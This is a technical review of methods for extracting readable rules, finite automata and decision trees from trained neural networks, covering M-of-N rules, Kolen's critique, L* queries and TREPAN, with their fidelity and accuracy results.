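Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules from subset search often repeated a pattern. One unit needed four rules, each naming three of the conditions B, C, D and "not E". The single rule "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A" covers all four. An M-of-N rule like this holds when at least M of its N conditions are true, so one "5 of 10" rule replaces 252 ordinary ones. The form also suits promoters, because the protein can bond to the DNA at several sites and a promoter may work as long as enough of those bonds form.

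The extraction algorithm treats links of similar weight as interchangeable, so it only has to consider how many links in a group are active. Other researchers had a similar idea. According to Baron, Bochereau and Bourgine averaged similar weights to read bidding rules from their bridge-playing network. Towell and Shavlik's algorithm has six steps:

1. Group each unit's incoming links by weight, merging the two closest groups repeatedly until no two are closer than 0.25.
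2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on, and groups that no training example needs for its correct classification.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases by back-propagation with a steeper activation function, because the earlier steps may have changed when the units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a rule that adds up the weights of its true conditions and compares the total with the bias.
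6. Where possible, replace the weights and the bias with M-of-N conditions.

Shavlik gives the example of a unit Z with seven inputs and a bias of 11. The weights from A, C and F lie between 6.0 and 6.2, and those from B, D, E and G lie between 1.0 and 1.2. The first two steps turn these into three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. If at most one of A, C and F is on, the sum cannot exceed 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5. If two or more are on, the sum is at least 2 × 6.1 = 12.2. The bias lies between these figures, so the four small links never affect whether Z switches on, and step 3 removes them. The final rule is "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z". Subset search would need three rules to describe the same behaviour.

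Any bias between 10.5 and 12.2 gives the same rule. With a bias of 13, two large links would no longer be enough without a small one, and the rule would become "3 of {A, C, F}, or 2 of {A, C, F} and 1 of {B, D, E, G}". Some units need many such combinations. If step 6 would produce more than five rules for a unit, the algorithm leaves that unit as a weighted sum.

The argument about Z is a proof because it covers every possible input. The second test in step 3 is weaker. It switches off one group at a time and checks whether this matters for any training example, so a group it removes might still matter for a new case. Towell and Shavlik accept that the extracted rules may apply when the network's unit stays off and fail to apply when it switches on. They write that only copying a unit and all its links would limit the kinds of difference that can arise. Giving up exactness lets them use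 an algorithm whose running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links to a unit instead of exponentially.

### How closely the rules matched the networks

To test the method, Towell and Shavlik divided each problem's examples into ten parts and trained ten networks, leaving out a different part each time to use as the test set. They repeated this ten times, which gave 100 trained networks per problem.

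On promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate on new examples as the networks they came from. They were significantly more accurate than the subset rules and the rules from EITHER, C4.5 and LINUS, three programs that learn without a network. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules again matched the networks, and the subset rules were much worse. But LINUS and C4.5 did as well as the M-of-N rules there, and C4.5 uses neither a network nor any prior rules. Extracting rules from a network was therefore clearly more accurate than learning them without one only on promoters.

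The fidelity figures come from the same trials and cover the training examples only.

| Problem and method | Agreement with the network overall | Agreement where the network was right | Agreement where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, subset search | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Splice junctions, subset search | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |

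(The 99% cannot be an exact average of 0.98 and 0.10, so the paper probably rounded or averaged these figures in different ways.)

M-of-N rules did better overall than subset search, although the caps held subset search to about 300 rules. Without a cap, subset search would eventually reproduce any network whose units are strictly on or off, but with far more rules than anyone could read. The figures therefore compare two descriptions of limited size, which is the useful comparison for someone who has to read the rules.

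The last column has had less attention than the overall figures, but it shows a serious problem with using the rules as explanations. When a promoter network made a mistake, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer only one time in ten. Since there are only two possible answers, the rules were correct the other nine times. If a network mistakes an ordinary stretch of DNA for a promoter and a biologist asks why, the rules will usually classify that stretch as ordinary, so they give reasons for an answer the network did not give. People often want an explanation because they suspect a mistake, and the rules are least likely to describe what the network did when it has made one.

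High overall fidelity can easily hide this weakness, because accurate networks make few mistakes. If a network is wrong on 20 of 1,000 cases, rules that reproduce none of its errors can still agree with it 98% of the time. The last column is also less certain than the others, because its conditional figures are based only on the cases the networks got wrong. The splice-junction figures imply that these were only a few per cent of the training examples.

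The rules from subset search shared more of the networks' errors than the M-of-N rules did, but they also made many more errors of their own. On promoters, they misclassified 10% of the examples that the network classified correctly, compared with 2% for the M-of-N rules. A rule set that is often wrong will share some of the network's errors by accident, so sharing more of them does not make subset search a better guide to the networks.

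The design of the M-of-N algorithm probably contributes to the pattern. Step 3 keeps the groups of links needed to classify training examples correctly, and step 4 retrains the biases to reduce errors from the earlier steps. Both steps move the rules towards the correct answers, even where the network gave wrong ones.

In a further experiment, Towell and Shavlik used the MONK's problems, an artificial test with 432 imaginary figures described by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In one problem, a figure belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. They gave KBANN deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules, trained the networks on growing numbers of examples, and checked when the network and the extracted M-of-N rules classified all 432 figures correctly. In all but one of the conditions they plotted, the rules needed fewer examples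 than the network to do so. Wherever the rules succeeded and the network failed, the network still classified all its training examples correctly. Towell and Shavlik attribute its mistakes on the other figures to chance correlations among links with low weights, which extraction removes.

That makes extraction a good way to improve a set of rules, which was the main purpose of KBANN. However, the same low-weight links partly explain the network's mistakes, so a description that leaves them out cannot show why the mistakes happened. Towell and Shavlik say that fidelity matters if people are to use the rules to understand the network's behaviour, but they report the poor agreement on errors in a single sentence and do not discuss its consequences.

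### How readable the rules were

Subset search extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The M-of-N sets had fewer rules than the specialists' original sets and about the same number of conditions. The M-of-N algorithm extracted nine rules from a promoter network trained on all the examples. Towell and Shavlik made these counts before step 6, which simplifies the rules and can split one rule into several.

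Five of the nine promoter rules also remained weighted sums. One rule for the minus10 site adds 3.8 for each of four preferred nucleotides (T, A, A and T) at set positions, and the total must exceed 10. Three matches give 11.4, which is normally enough. But at two of the positions, the rule also adds 3.0 for one substitute nucleotide and subtracts 3.0 for another. If the remaining position has a penalised nucleotide, the total drops to 8.4 and the rule fails. Two matches and one acceptable substitute give 10.6, so the rule can succeed. A reader has to do this arithmetic to understand the rule.

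Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" but far more comprehensible than the network of 3,000 links behind them. They add that biologists already use a similar notation, the weight matrix. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, doubt that such sums are completely symbolic and think people might find them hard to reason about. Their own method compares a unit's weights with a set of templates, each standing for an M-of-N rule, and picks the closest. A unit with 20 inputs has more than 46 billion possible M-of-N rules, but if the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, the method has to examine only 110 templates.

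For promoters, Alexander and Mozer obtained a single rule, which requires any five of thirteen listed nucleotides. The rule is much easier to understand than their network but less accurate. It classified 87.6% of new examples correctly, while the network classified 94.2% correctly. They put the accuracy of Towell and Shavlik's method on the same task at between 93% and 96%.

The murkier rules still confirmed the importance of most of the nucleotides in the original rules, but they allowed imperfect matches and dropped the requirements about conformation altogether. The learning program EITHER also dropped these requirements, and another, LINUS, seldom used them, so the result is unlikely to come from the extraction method alone. Towell and Shavlik took the result as evidence that nucleotides outside the two contact sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. The agreement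 between programs supports this conclusion about DNA even if the extracted rules describe the network imperfectly.

### Whether hidden units keep their meanings

The promoter rules are readable largely because they contain names such as minus35. These names come from the rules that KBANN inserted, and the algorithm assumes that training does not significantly change what each hidden unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik examined trained networks and found that the meanings were usually quite stable, though they cite work by Sutton that casts doubt on this as a general rule.

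The assumption is weakest where the specialists' rules are incomplete. Towell and Shavlik explain that if a network needs a concept for which it has no unit, training will change an existing unit to cover it, often shifting that unit's meaning so far that its name may no longer fit. Shavlik describes experiments in which Towell damaged a set of rules before inserting them. KBANN did worse than a standard network only after irrelevant conditions had enlarged the rules by half, but removing a quarter of the conditions was enough to make it worse. KBANN was thus better at discarding false knowledge than at discovering missing knowledge.

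Measuring accuracy and fidelity would not reveal that a unit's name had become wrong. Suppose training turned the minus35 unit into a detector of something else. The extracted rules could agree with the network on every example and still mislead a biologist about what the network was detecting. To catch this, someone has to compare each unit's new rule with its original one, and Towell and Shavlik suggest that the system should at least flag large shifts for review.

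In an ordinary network, hidden units have no names to begin with. Training starts from random weights and often produces distributed representations, with each concept spread over many units. The weights also don't tend to fall into groups. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an early account of the method, states that randomly configured networks violate the method's assumptions.

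Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, dealt with the grouping problem by training networks with soft weight-sharing, Nowlan and Hinton's method for drawing weights into clusters. The M-of-N algorithm then worked on networks that had started without any rules. Craven and Shavlik judged the extracted rules reasonably comprehensible, and the rules classified new cases better than those from C4.5.

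Clustered weights shorten a unit's rule but do not give the unit a meaning. Craven's 1996 thesis points out that trained networks often use many hidden units to represent a smaller number of features, so a rule about one unit may not correspond to anything the network as a whole has learned. A larger network yields more rules, even if what it has learned is no more complicated. Training a network specially to produce readable rules also changes what it is likely to learn. If an ordinary network suits a problem best, extracting rules from a specially trained one leaves the better network unexplained.

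## Finite automata from recurrent networks, and the charge that they are illusory

Unlike the networks in the previous section, which take one fixed set of inputs and answer once, a recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, its hidden units receive the new symbol and their own outputs from the previous step. Its answer depends on everything it has read, so rules about a single set of inputs cannot describe it, and researchers turned to finite automata instead.

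A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. In this field, a language is a set of strings. For example, an automaton for the language of all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state at each 1, stays in the same state at each 0, and accepts the string if it finishes in "even". A language is called regular if some finite automaton can recognise it.

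A recurrent network has no such table. Imagine one with a single hidden unit, whose output s starts at 0. Writing σ for the logistic function, the network updates s as follows:

after reading 0: s becomes σ(3s − 1.4)

after reading 1: s becomes σ(1.5 − 3s)

The network answers "even" if s ends below 0.5. The string 1 takes s to 0.82 and the string 11 takes it to 0.28, so both answers are right. The network is also right for every other string of up to five symbols. But during a run of 0s, s rises through 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.48 to 0.51, so the network answers "odd" for 000000, even though that string contains no 1s.

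### Dividing the hidden states into regions

In 1989, Cleeremans and colleagues concluded that the hidden activity of a trained recurrent network forms clusters, which can represent the states of the automaton behind its training strings. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, credit them with this observation. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, demonstrated one way of extracting a complete automaton. The method that later researchers used most came from Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, at about the same time. It has four steps:

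1. Train the network on strings labelled as inside or outside the language.
2. Divide the output range of each of the N hidden units into q equal parts, which gives q to the power N regions.
3. Starting from the network's initial state, feed in each symbol and note which region the hidden units move to. A new region becomes a new state of the automaton, and a region already visited only gains an arrow. The first point to arrive in a region stands for the whole region. Continue until every state has an arrow for every symbol.
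4. Minimise the automaton with a standard algorithm that merges states no string can tell apart.

With q = 2, the imaginary network has two regions, s below 0.5 and s above it. From s = 0, reading 0 leads to 0.20 in the lower region and reading 1 leads to 0.82 in the upper one. From 0.82, reading 0 leads to 0.74, still in the upper region, and reading 1 leads to 0.28 in the lower one. These four transitions complete the table and give the correct automaton for an even number of 1s. It accepts 000000, which the network rejects. The procedure misses the upward creep in s because it follows only the first point in each region. With q = 20, it would record the creep and yield a larger automaton that rejects 000000, as the network does.

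Giles and colleagues tested the method on a random ten-state automaton that they had not looked at. They trained four networks, with six or ten hidden units, on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, and three learned all the strings. Different values of q produced different automata, many with more than 100 states, but one ten-state automaton appeared repeatedly. They guessed that it matched the original, and it did. The trained networks misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1%, while the extracted automaton makes no errors on strings of any length.

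Omlin and Giles then studied how to choose among the automata. They chose the smallest one that classified every training string correctly. They trained 25 networks on each of several training sets from another ten-state language and measured the average errors.

| Training strings | Network errors, up to 15 symbols | Automaton errors, up to 15 symbols | Network errors, 1,000 symbols | Automaton errors, 1,000 symbols |
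|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% |

This method works well for learning a language when there are enough examples, but it is weaker as an account of the network. If a network is wrong on 25.89% of long strings and its automaton on 12.39%, the two must disagree on at least 13.5% of them. The selection rule contributes to this disagreement because it checks the automaton only against the training strings, not against the network's answers on other strings. For the imaginary network, with training strings of up to five symbols, the rule would choose the two-state automaton, which does not reproduce the network's mistake on 000000.

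The creep is real. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute trained networks' errors on long strings to the instability of their learned states.

### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1993) argued that the extracted automata could be illusory. He started from the textbook definition, under which two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. In the automaton for an even number of 1s, the strings 0 and 11 lead to the same state because adding the same symbols to either string always gives the same output. In the imaginary network, a division at 0.5 groups s = 0 and s = 0.48 together as "even", but one more 0 takes the first to 0.20 and the second to 0.51, which is on the other side of the division. They are therefore different states under the definition.

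A finer division would separate those two, but Kolen pointed out that for some systems no finite division is fine enough. One of his examples is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. Suppose the output is A when the number is below 0.5 and B otherwise. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the outputs agree for six doublings. The seventh gives 0.400 and 0.528, so the outputs are A and B. Because each doubling also doubles the gap, any two different starting numbers eventually give different outputs. Every number is therefore a separate state, and a machine with finitely many states must treat some different states as the same.

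Kolen showed that a recurrent network with only three hidden units can be sensitive to initial conditions, which is one mark of chaos. He started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some of the points gave output A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole range of states the network can reach. If an extraction method treats the original ball as one state, that state has several successors for the same input, so the extracted machine appears to act at random even though the network is deterministic. Kolen accepted that clustering can work for feedforward networks, where each layer keeps neighbouring points together, but a recurrent network applies the same transformation repeatedly, which can separate them.

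His other argument was that the kind of machine an observer finds can depend on how the observer divides the states. For example, an observer might watch a white dot on a steadily spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, write "r" if the dot is to the right of a vertical line and "l" if it is to the left. If the wheel turns 36 degrees between observations, the record repeats five r's and then five l's. At 38 degrees, a run of r's and the run of l's after it have lengths 5 and 5, 5 and 4, or 4 and 5. At any speed, the lengths of these two runs differ by at most one.

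Kolen treated each run of r's with its following l's as a sentence, and collected the sentences from wheels of every speed into one language. Recognising this language requires comparing the number of l's with the number of r's. Both numbers can be arbitrarily large, so no finite automaton is enough. A machine with a stack can recognise it by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l, so the language is context-free, one level above regular in the standard hierarchy.

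If the circle is divided into three regions, r, c and l, a sentence becomes a run of r's, a run of c's and a run of l's, and the three lengths again differ by at most one. A stack no longer suffices, because comparing the r's with the c's empties it before the l's arrive. The language is now context-sensitive, a level above context-free, although the wheel has not changed. Kolen concluded that it is the researcher's bias that makes a continuous system equivalent to a finite automaton.

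The wheel is a weaker objection to extraction than the chaotic network. Its languages come from a population of wheels, since a single wheel at a given speed produces at most three different sentences in the two-region case. The observer also decides what counts as the wheel's output, whereas Giles's networks have an output unit that accepts or rejects each string. Once the outputs are fixed, Kolen's definition determines which hidden states are the same. A researcher can still choose a bad division of the states, but this definition provides a standard for judging it. The chaotic network's sensitivity to initial conditions is harder to answer, because it can make every finite division wrong. However, Kolen specified that network by an equation, so his paper leaves open how often training on a language produces a chaotic network.

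He also conceded that a network's actual dynamics may not matter if someone trains it only to obtain an automaton and then throws the network away. This applies to much of what Giles and colleagues did, since they described the network as a tool for obtaining an automaton that people could use independently of it. The concession does not extend to using the automaton to explain the network. Kolen added that efficient algorithms for learning regular languages already existed, citing one that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

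### Training networks to have states, and testing whether they do

One reply was to change the networks. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, assumed that the task needs a finite set of true states and that the observed hidden activity is a noisy version of one of them. Their network, DOLCE, estimates how likely each true state is and replaces the hidden activity with the average of the true states, weighted by those likelihoods. As the training error falls, the assumed noise falls too, until the average nearly equals one state. A penalty during training removes states the task does not need.

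Das and Mozer tested DOLCE on seven small languages that Masaru Tomita devised in 1982 and that became the field's standard test. One of them contains every string without three consecutive 0s. On 3,000 new strings per language, DOLCE outperformed an ordinary recurrent network and two other ways of imposing discrete states. Creep is much less of a problem in such a network, because each step pulls the activity back to a state. But like Craven and Shavlik's networks with clustered weights, DOLCE doesn't explain ordinary networks. Omlin and Giles objected that building in clustering might make it harder to learn languages that an ordinary network learns easily.

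Another reply was to find out which ordinary networks act as finite automata. Mike Casey proved in 1996 that if a network robustly models a finite automaton, the method of Giles and colleagues will recover it, provided the method divides the network's state space into small enough regions. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, looked for a way to tell whether a trained network models a finite automaton in this way. They divided the state space of a network with two hidden units into a grid of 200 by 200 points and then 500 by 500, and extracted an automaton from each. As the grid gets finer, the number of states in the extracted automaton should level off if the network acts as a finite automaton and keep growing if it doesn't.

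They trained one network on each of Tomita's seven sets of strings. Two appeared to be finite automata once they had learned their strings, and two more did after further training. The other three did not, even after 10,000 passes through the training data. One of these had learned strings that repeat "10", for which three states are enough, but its automaton had 341 states at the lower resolution and 881 at the higher. An automaton could also change abruptly between consecutive passes, as when a shift of about 0.004 in the weights reduced one from 2,564 states to four.

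This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the problem Kolen described arises in trained networks. Tomita's training sets are small, and a network can fit them in many ways, so larger sets might produce more regular networks. Blair and Pollack also showed that a rough automaton can still be informative. Their second approximation to the "10" network allows several arrows for the same symbol, but they could still infer from it that the network rejects every string ending in 1.

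Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues (1998) also tried the method on English. In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, they trained a network to predict the next part of speech in 106 sentences from a primary-school reader. The network was right 69% of the time, and an 18-state automaton extracted from it was right 60% of the time. Predicting from the two preceding parts of speech scored 62%. When a cluster had several possible successors, the researchers kept the most frequent one, which removes the ambiguity Kolen described from the automaton but not from the network.

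In his thesis *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006), which includes his 2005 review, Jacobsson found that the field had hardly advanced. Researchers had used eight ways of dividing up the hidden states without comparing them, and nobody had replaced the first method with a significantly better one. No study had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Jacobsson agreed that Kolen's criticism was justified, but thought the useful question was how well a finite machine approximates a network, since every method of analysis has limits that its users must know.

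Jacobsson's own program, CrySSMEx, fits Kolen's definition of a state better because it groups hidden states by what happens next, not by how close together they are. It begins with a machine that has a single state. The program splits a state if the recorded runs show it leading to different outputs or successors for the same input, and merges states that behave alike. It repeats this until each state has only one output and one successor for each input. Jacobsson applied it to 100 networks that predicted strings of up to ten a's followed by equally many b's, and obtained an eleven-state machine from each. Extraction with a regular grid needed between 25 and 70 states. CrySSMEx also extracted a 19-state machine from a network with 1,000 hidden units and small random weights.

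On chaotic systems, CrySSMEx behaved as Kolen's argument implies. As the program refined the machines, they predicted the system correctly for longer, but the number of states grew exponentially and the program did not finish. Stopping early can also mislead. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, analysed a network that predicted the next word. An early machine sometimes predicted the end of a sentence after "woman" where that would be ungrammatical, a mistake the network never made. Even a finished machine describes the network only on the recorded strings. The language of equal numbers of a's and b's is not regular, and eleven states were enough only because the recorded strings were short.

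### Learning the automaton by asking questions

Angluin's L* algorithm learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher either confirms that a proposed automaton is correct or gives a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

The algorithm rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states as follows: two strings u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, either both uw and vw belong to the language or neither does, and the groups of equivalent strings are the states of the smallest automaton. This is Kolen's definition of a state, applied to strings. L* approximates this equivalence with a growing list of test continuations. To learn the language of strings with an even number of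 1s, it first queries the empty string (yes), 0 (yes) and 1 (no). Since the empty string and 1 get different answers, they must lead to different states. L* then queries 10 (no) and 11 (yes), after which it can propose a two-state automaton.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher, much as the program TREPAN had queried feedforward networks in the 1990s. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the string through the network, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can try infinitely many strings. In the imaginary network's case, the correct answer to the two-state proposal would be the string 000000, but someone has to find it.

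Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples with a second automaton, which they build by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with just one. They follow both automata in parallel until the two conflict, then run the relevant strings through the network. If the network and the L* automaton classify a string differently, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to revise its automaton. Otherwise, the division was too coarse, and they split a region. Earlier methods fixed the division in advance, but Weiss and colleagues refine it only when they find a conflict.

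On networks with 100 hidden units per layer, the method recovered each of Tomita's languages in under two seconds. It reached the exact target language in 36 of 54 trials with random languages. The coarsest version of the older method, a grid that divided each unit's range in half, could not produce a complete automaton for the random-language networks in 1,000 seconds, and had often generated more than 60,000 states by then.

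The results on flawed networks are more useful for explanation. One network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds. Omlin and Giles's rule would favour an automaton that rejects "25.net", and so conceal the fault. But Weiss and colleagues did not obtain a good description of this network. Their last automaton had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings, and they suspect no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

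A network trained on balanced parentheses gave a better result. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, but successive counterexamples let L* extend its automaton one level deeper at a time. The final automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings, compared with 87.12% when random sampling supplied the counterexamples. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

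### Recurrent networks and transformers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends these methods to other kinds of input and output. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata from networks whose inputs are vectors of decimal numbers instead of a few symbols, so the alphabet can be infinite. The paper still uses Tomita's languages for comparison. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) extracts automata that write an output string as they read. The method clusters a recurrent network's hidden states and splits any cluster with ambiguous successors.

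*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) returns to the parity of the number of 1s and uses extraction to study how a network learns it. The procedure starts with a separate state for each input sequence and merges two states only if every possible next symbol takes the network from both to the same hidden activity. Two states that meet this condition also meet Kolen's, because the network's activity is identical from then on.

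Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not pass a single hidden state from one symbol to the next, so they have no ready-made set of states to divide. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes work from 2024 that treats the transformer as a closed box. The researchers first approximated the transformer's behaviour with an automaton whose states are continuous, then converted that into a finite one. Either step could therefore cause a disagreement between the finite automaton and the transformer. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests state-based descriptions of transformers against cases where the true answer is known.

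*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of Angluin's original learning algorithm. The proof assumes a teacher that answers equivalence queries correctly, which a neural network cannot do. Weiss and colleagues warn that even when their two automata agree completely, the network may differ from both.

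## Rules learned by questioning the network, 1994 to 1996

Until 1994, most programs that extracted rules from feedforward networks searched through sets of conditions, checking each one against the network. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) treated extraction as a learning problem instead. Their program learned how the network behaves from examples of its answers.

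A program that learns about a network can make up any patient it likes and get the network's answer at once, whereas one that learns from hospital records has only the patients in those records, each of whom a doctor has to diagnose. Learning theorists call such a source of answers an oracle. Saito and Nakano's earlier RN method also relied on the network's answers alone, but it varied only one input at a time around training examples. Later surveys call methods that learn from a network's answers pedagogical.

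According to Craven, the 1994 program checked whether the network gives the same answer for every case in a region, which amounts to checking whether a rule is true. This is easy to check for a single unit but hard for a network with hidden layers. The program also produced separate if-then rules, and cases that no rule covers become harder to find as the number of rules grows. Craven and Shavlik therefore switched to asking the network about one case at a time, and to decision trees, which give an answer for every possible case from the start.

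### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published in 1996, presented TREPAN, a program that describes a trained network as a decision tree. Each internal node of the tree holds a yes-or-no test, and each leaf holds an answer. To trepan is to cut a hole in a skull, and Craven says the name also stands for "trees parroting networks". The program does not use the network's weights, so it can describe any model that sorts cases into classes.

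TREPAN first runs the training examples through the network and replaces their correct answers with the network's. If the network misdiagnoses a patient, TREPAN trains its decision tree to make the same misdiagnosis.

The program then invents further cases. An ordinary tree-learning program such as C4.5 runs short of examples as its tree grows. If it starts with 272 patients and every test divides them evenly, only 17 are left at each node after four levels, too few to choose a good test. In the 1996 experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test, and invented as many as it needed to make up for a shortage of training data. It draws the value of each feature separately. For a feature with a few possible values, it follows their frequencies in the training data, and for a measurement such as cholesterol, it uses a smooth curve fitted to the training values. An invented case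 must also satisfy the tests on the path to the node where the program needs it.

Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN always expands the node with the highest score:

score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is measured only on those cases. Suppose that 40% of cases reach node A, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach node B, where it agrees 50% of the time. A's score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and B's is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which are the shares of all cases on which the tree and the network disagree at each node. TREPAN therefore expands B, although four times as many cases reach A.

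The score is an upper limit on what expanding a node could gain, and the actual gain may be smaller. One more test might separate all the cases at A, while the cases at B might be so mixed that no short test separates them. Craven compared this order of growth with adding a whole level at a time and found about the same fidelity on six tasks. The main benefit of this order is that a user can stop growing the tree at any size.

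To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers. In Craven's thesis, the measure is information gain, the drop in uncertainty about the answer. If a node holds 500 cases that the network calls "disease" and 500 that it calls "healthy", the uncertainty is 1 bit. A test that splits them into one group with 400 "disease" and 100 "healthy" cases and another with the reverse leaves 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28. TREPAN then tries to turn that condition into an M-of-N test by adding conditions one at a time. It can keep M the same, which turns "2 of {a, b}" into "2 of {a, b, c}" and makes the test easier to pass. It can also raise M, which gives "3 of {a, b, c}", a harder test.

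TREPAN does not allow the same feature to appear in more than one M-of-N test on a path. It has to invent cases that pass all the tests on the path, and if those tests shared features, finding such a case could be a very hard logical problem.

A node becomes a leaf when the network almost certainly gives the same answer to every case there. In the 1996 experiments, the program had to be 95% confident that at least 95% of the node's cases shared one answer. Craven's thesis gives a formula for the number of cases this takes, provided that they all agree:

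number of cases = z²(1 − ε) / ε

Here ε is the tolerated share of exceptions, 0.05, and z is 1.645, the standard value for 95% confidence. The result is about 52 cases. The user also limits the size of the whole tree, and in these experiments the limit was 15 internal nodes.

### Results on four tasks

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks with two possible answers each. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients from 13 features, recognise promoters among 468 DNA sequences, recognise protein-coding stretches among 20,000 stretches of DNA, and identify the party of each of 435 members of the US Congress from 15 votes. They removed one revealing vote, on physicians' fees, to make the last task harder. For comparison, they ran C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which learn trees directly from the training data. Like TREPAN, ID2-of-3 uses M-of-N tests. All the figures are for cases outside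 the training data.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 74.6% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those learned directly from the data on every task, and the difference was significant on all but promoters. ID2-of-3 also builds trees with M-of-N tests, so its lower scores suggest that TREPAN's advantage came from the network's answers to thousands of extra cases rather than from those tests.

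A fidelity of 94.1% on 303 patients means the tree and the network disagreed about roughly 18 of them. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, either the tree or the network must have been right in each disagreement. The network was right about some 256 patients overall and the tree about 248, so the network was right in about 13 of the disagreements and the tree in about 5.

Craven and Shavlik do not report how often the trees reproduced the networks' mistakes, but the same arithmetic can be used to work it out. The heart-disease networks misdiagnosed about 47 patients, and the trees gave the same wrong diagnosis for about 42 of them, or 90%. The share was about 83% for voting, 58% for protein coding and 40% for promoters. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules had matched their promoter networks' mistakes only 10% of the time. The two promoter figures are not strictly comparable, since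 Towell and Shavlik used a smaller set of sequences and measured agreement on training examples. Still, the designs would lead one to expect a difference in this direction, because Towell and Shavlik's algorithm adjusted its rules towards the correct answers, whereas TREPAN learns only from the network's answers.

The trees still did worst on promoters, where their fidelity to the networks (85.7%) was slightly lower than their accuracy at identifying promoters (87.6%). Craven attributes this to the promoter networks giving weight to many of the 57 positions in the sequence, which only a fairly large tree could express.

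### How readable the trees were

TREPAN's trees had fewer internal nodes than C4.5's on all four tasks. The gap was widest on protein coding, where TREPAN's trees averaged 10 nodes and C4.5's averaged 155. However, a C4.5 node tests one feature, while one of TREPAN's M-of-N nodes can test dozens. TREPAN's trees still had far fewer conditions than C4.5's on protein coding (36 against 155), but they had more on promoters (23.8 against 11.2).

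Craven's thesis includes sample trees from later runs with different settings. The protein-coding tree has only two internal nodes, but their tests are "11 of 13" and "14 of 28", and each condition requires a particular three-letter DNA word to be present or absent. Three of the 13 conditions require the absence of TAA, TAG and TGA, the words that end a protein. A sequence can fail any two of the 13 conditions and still pass the test, so it could contain two of these stop signals, although a biologist would treat even one as nearly decisive evidence against coding.

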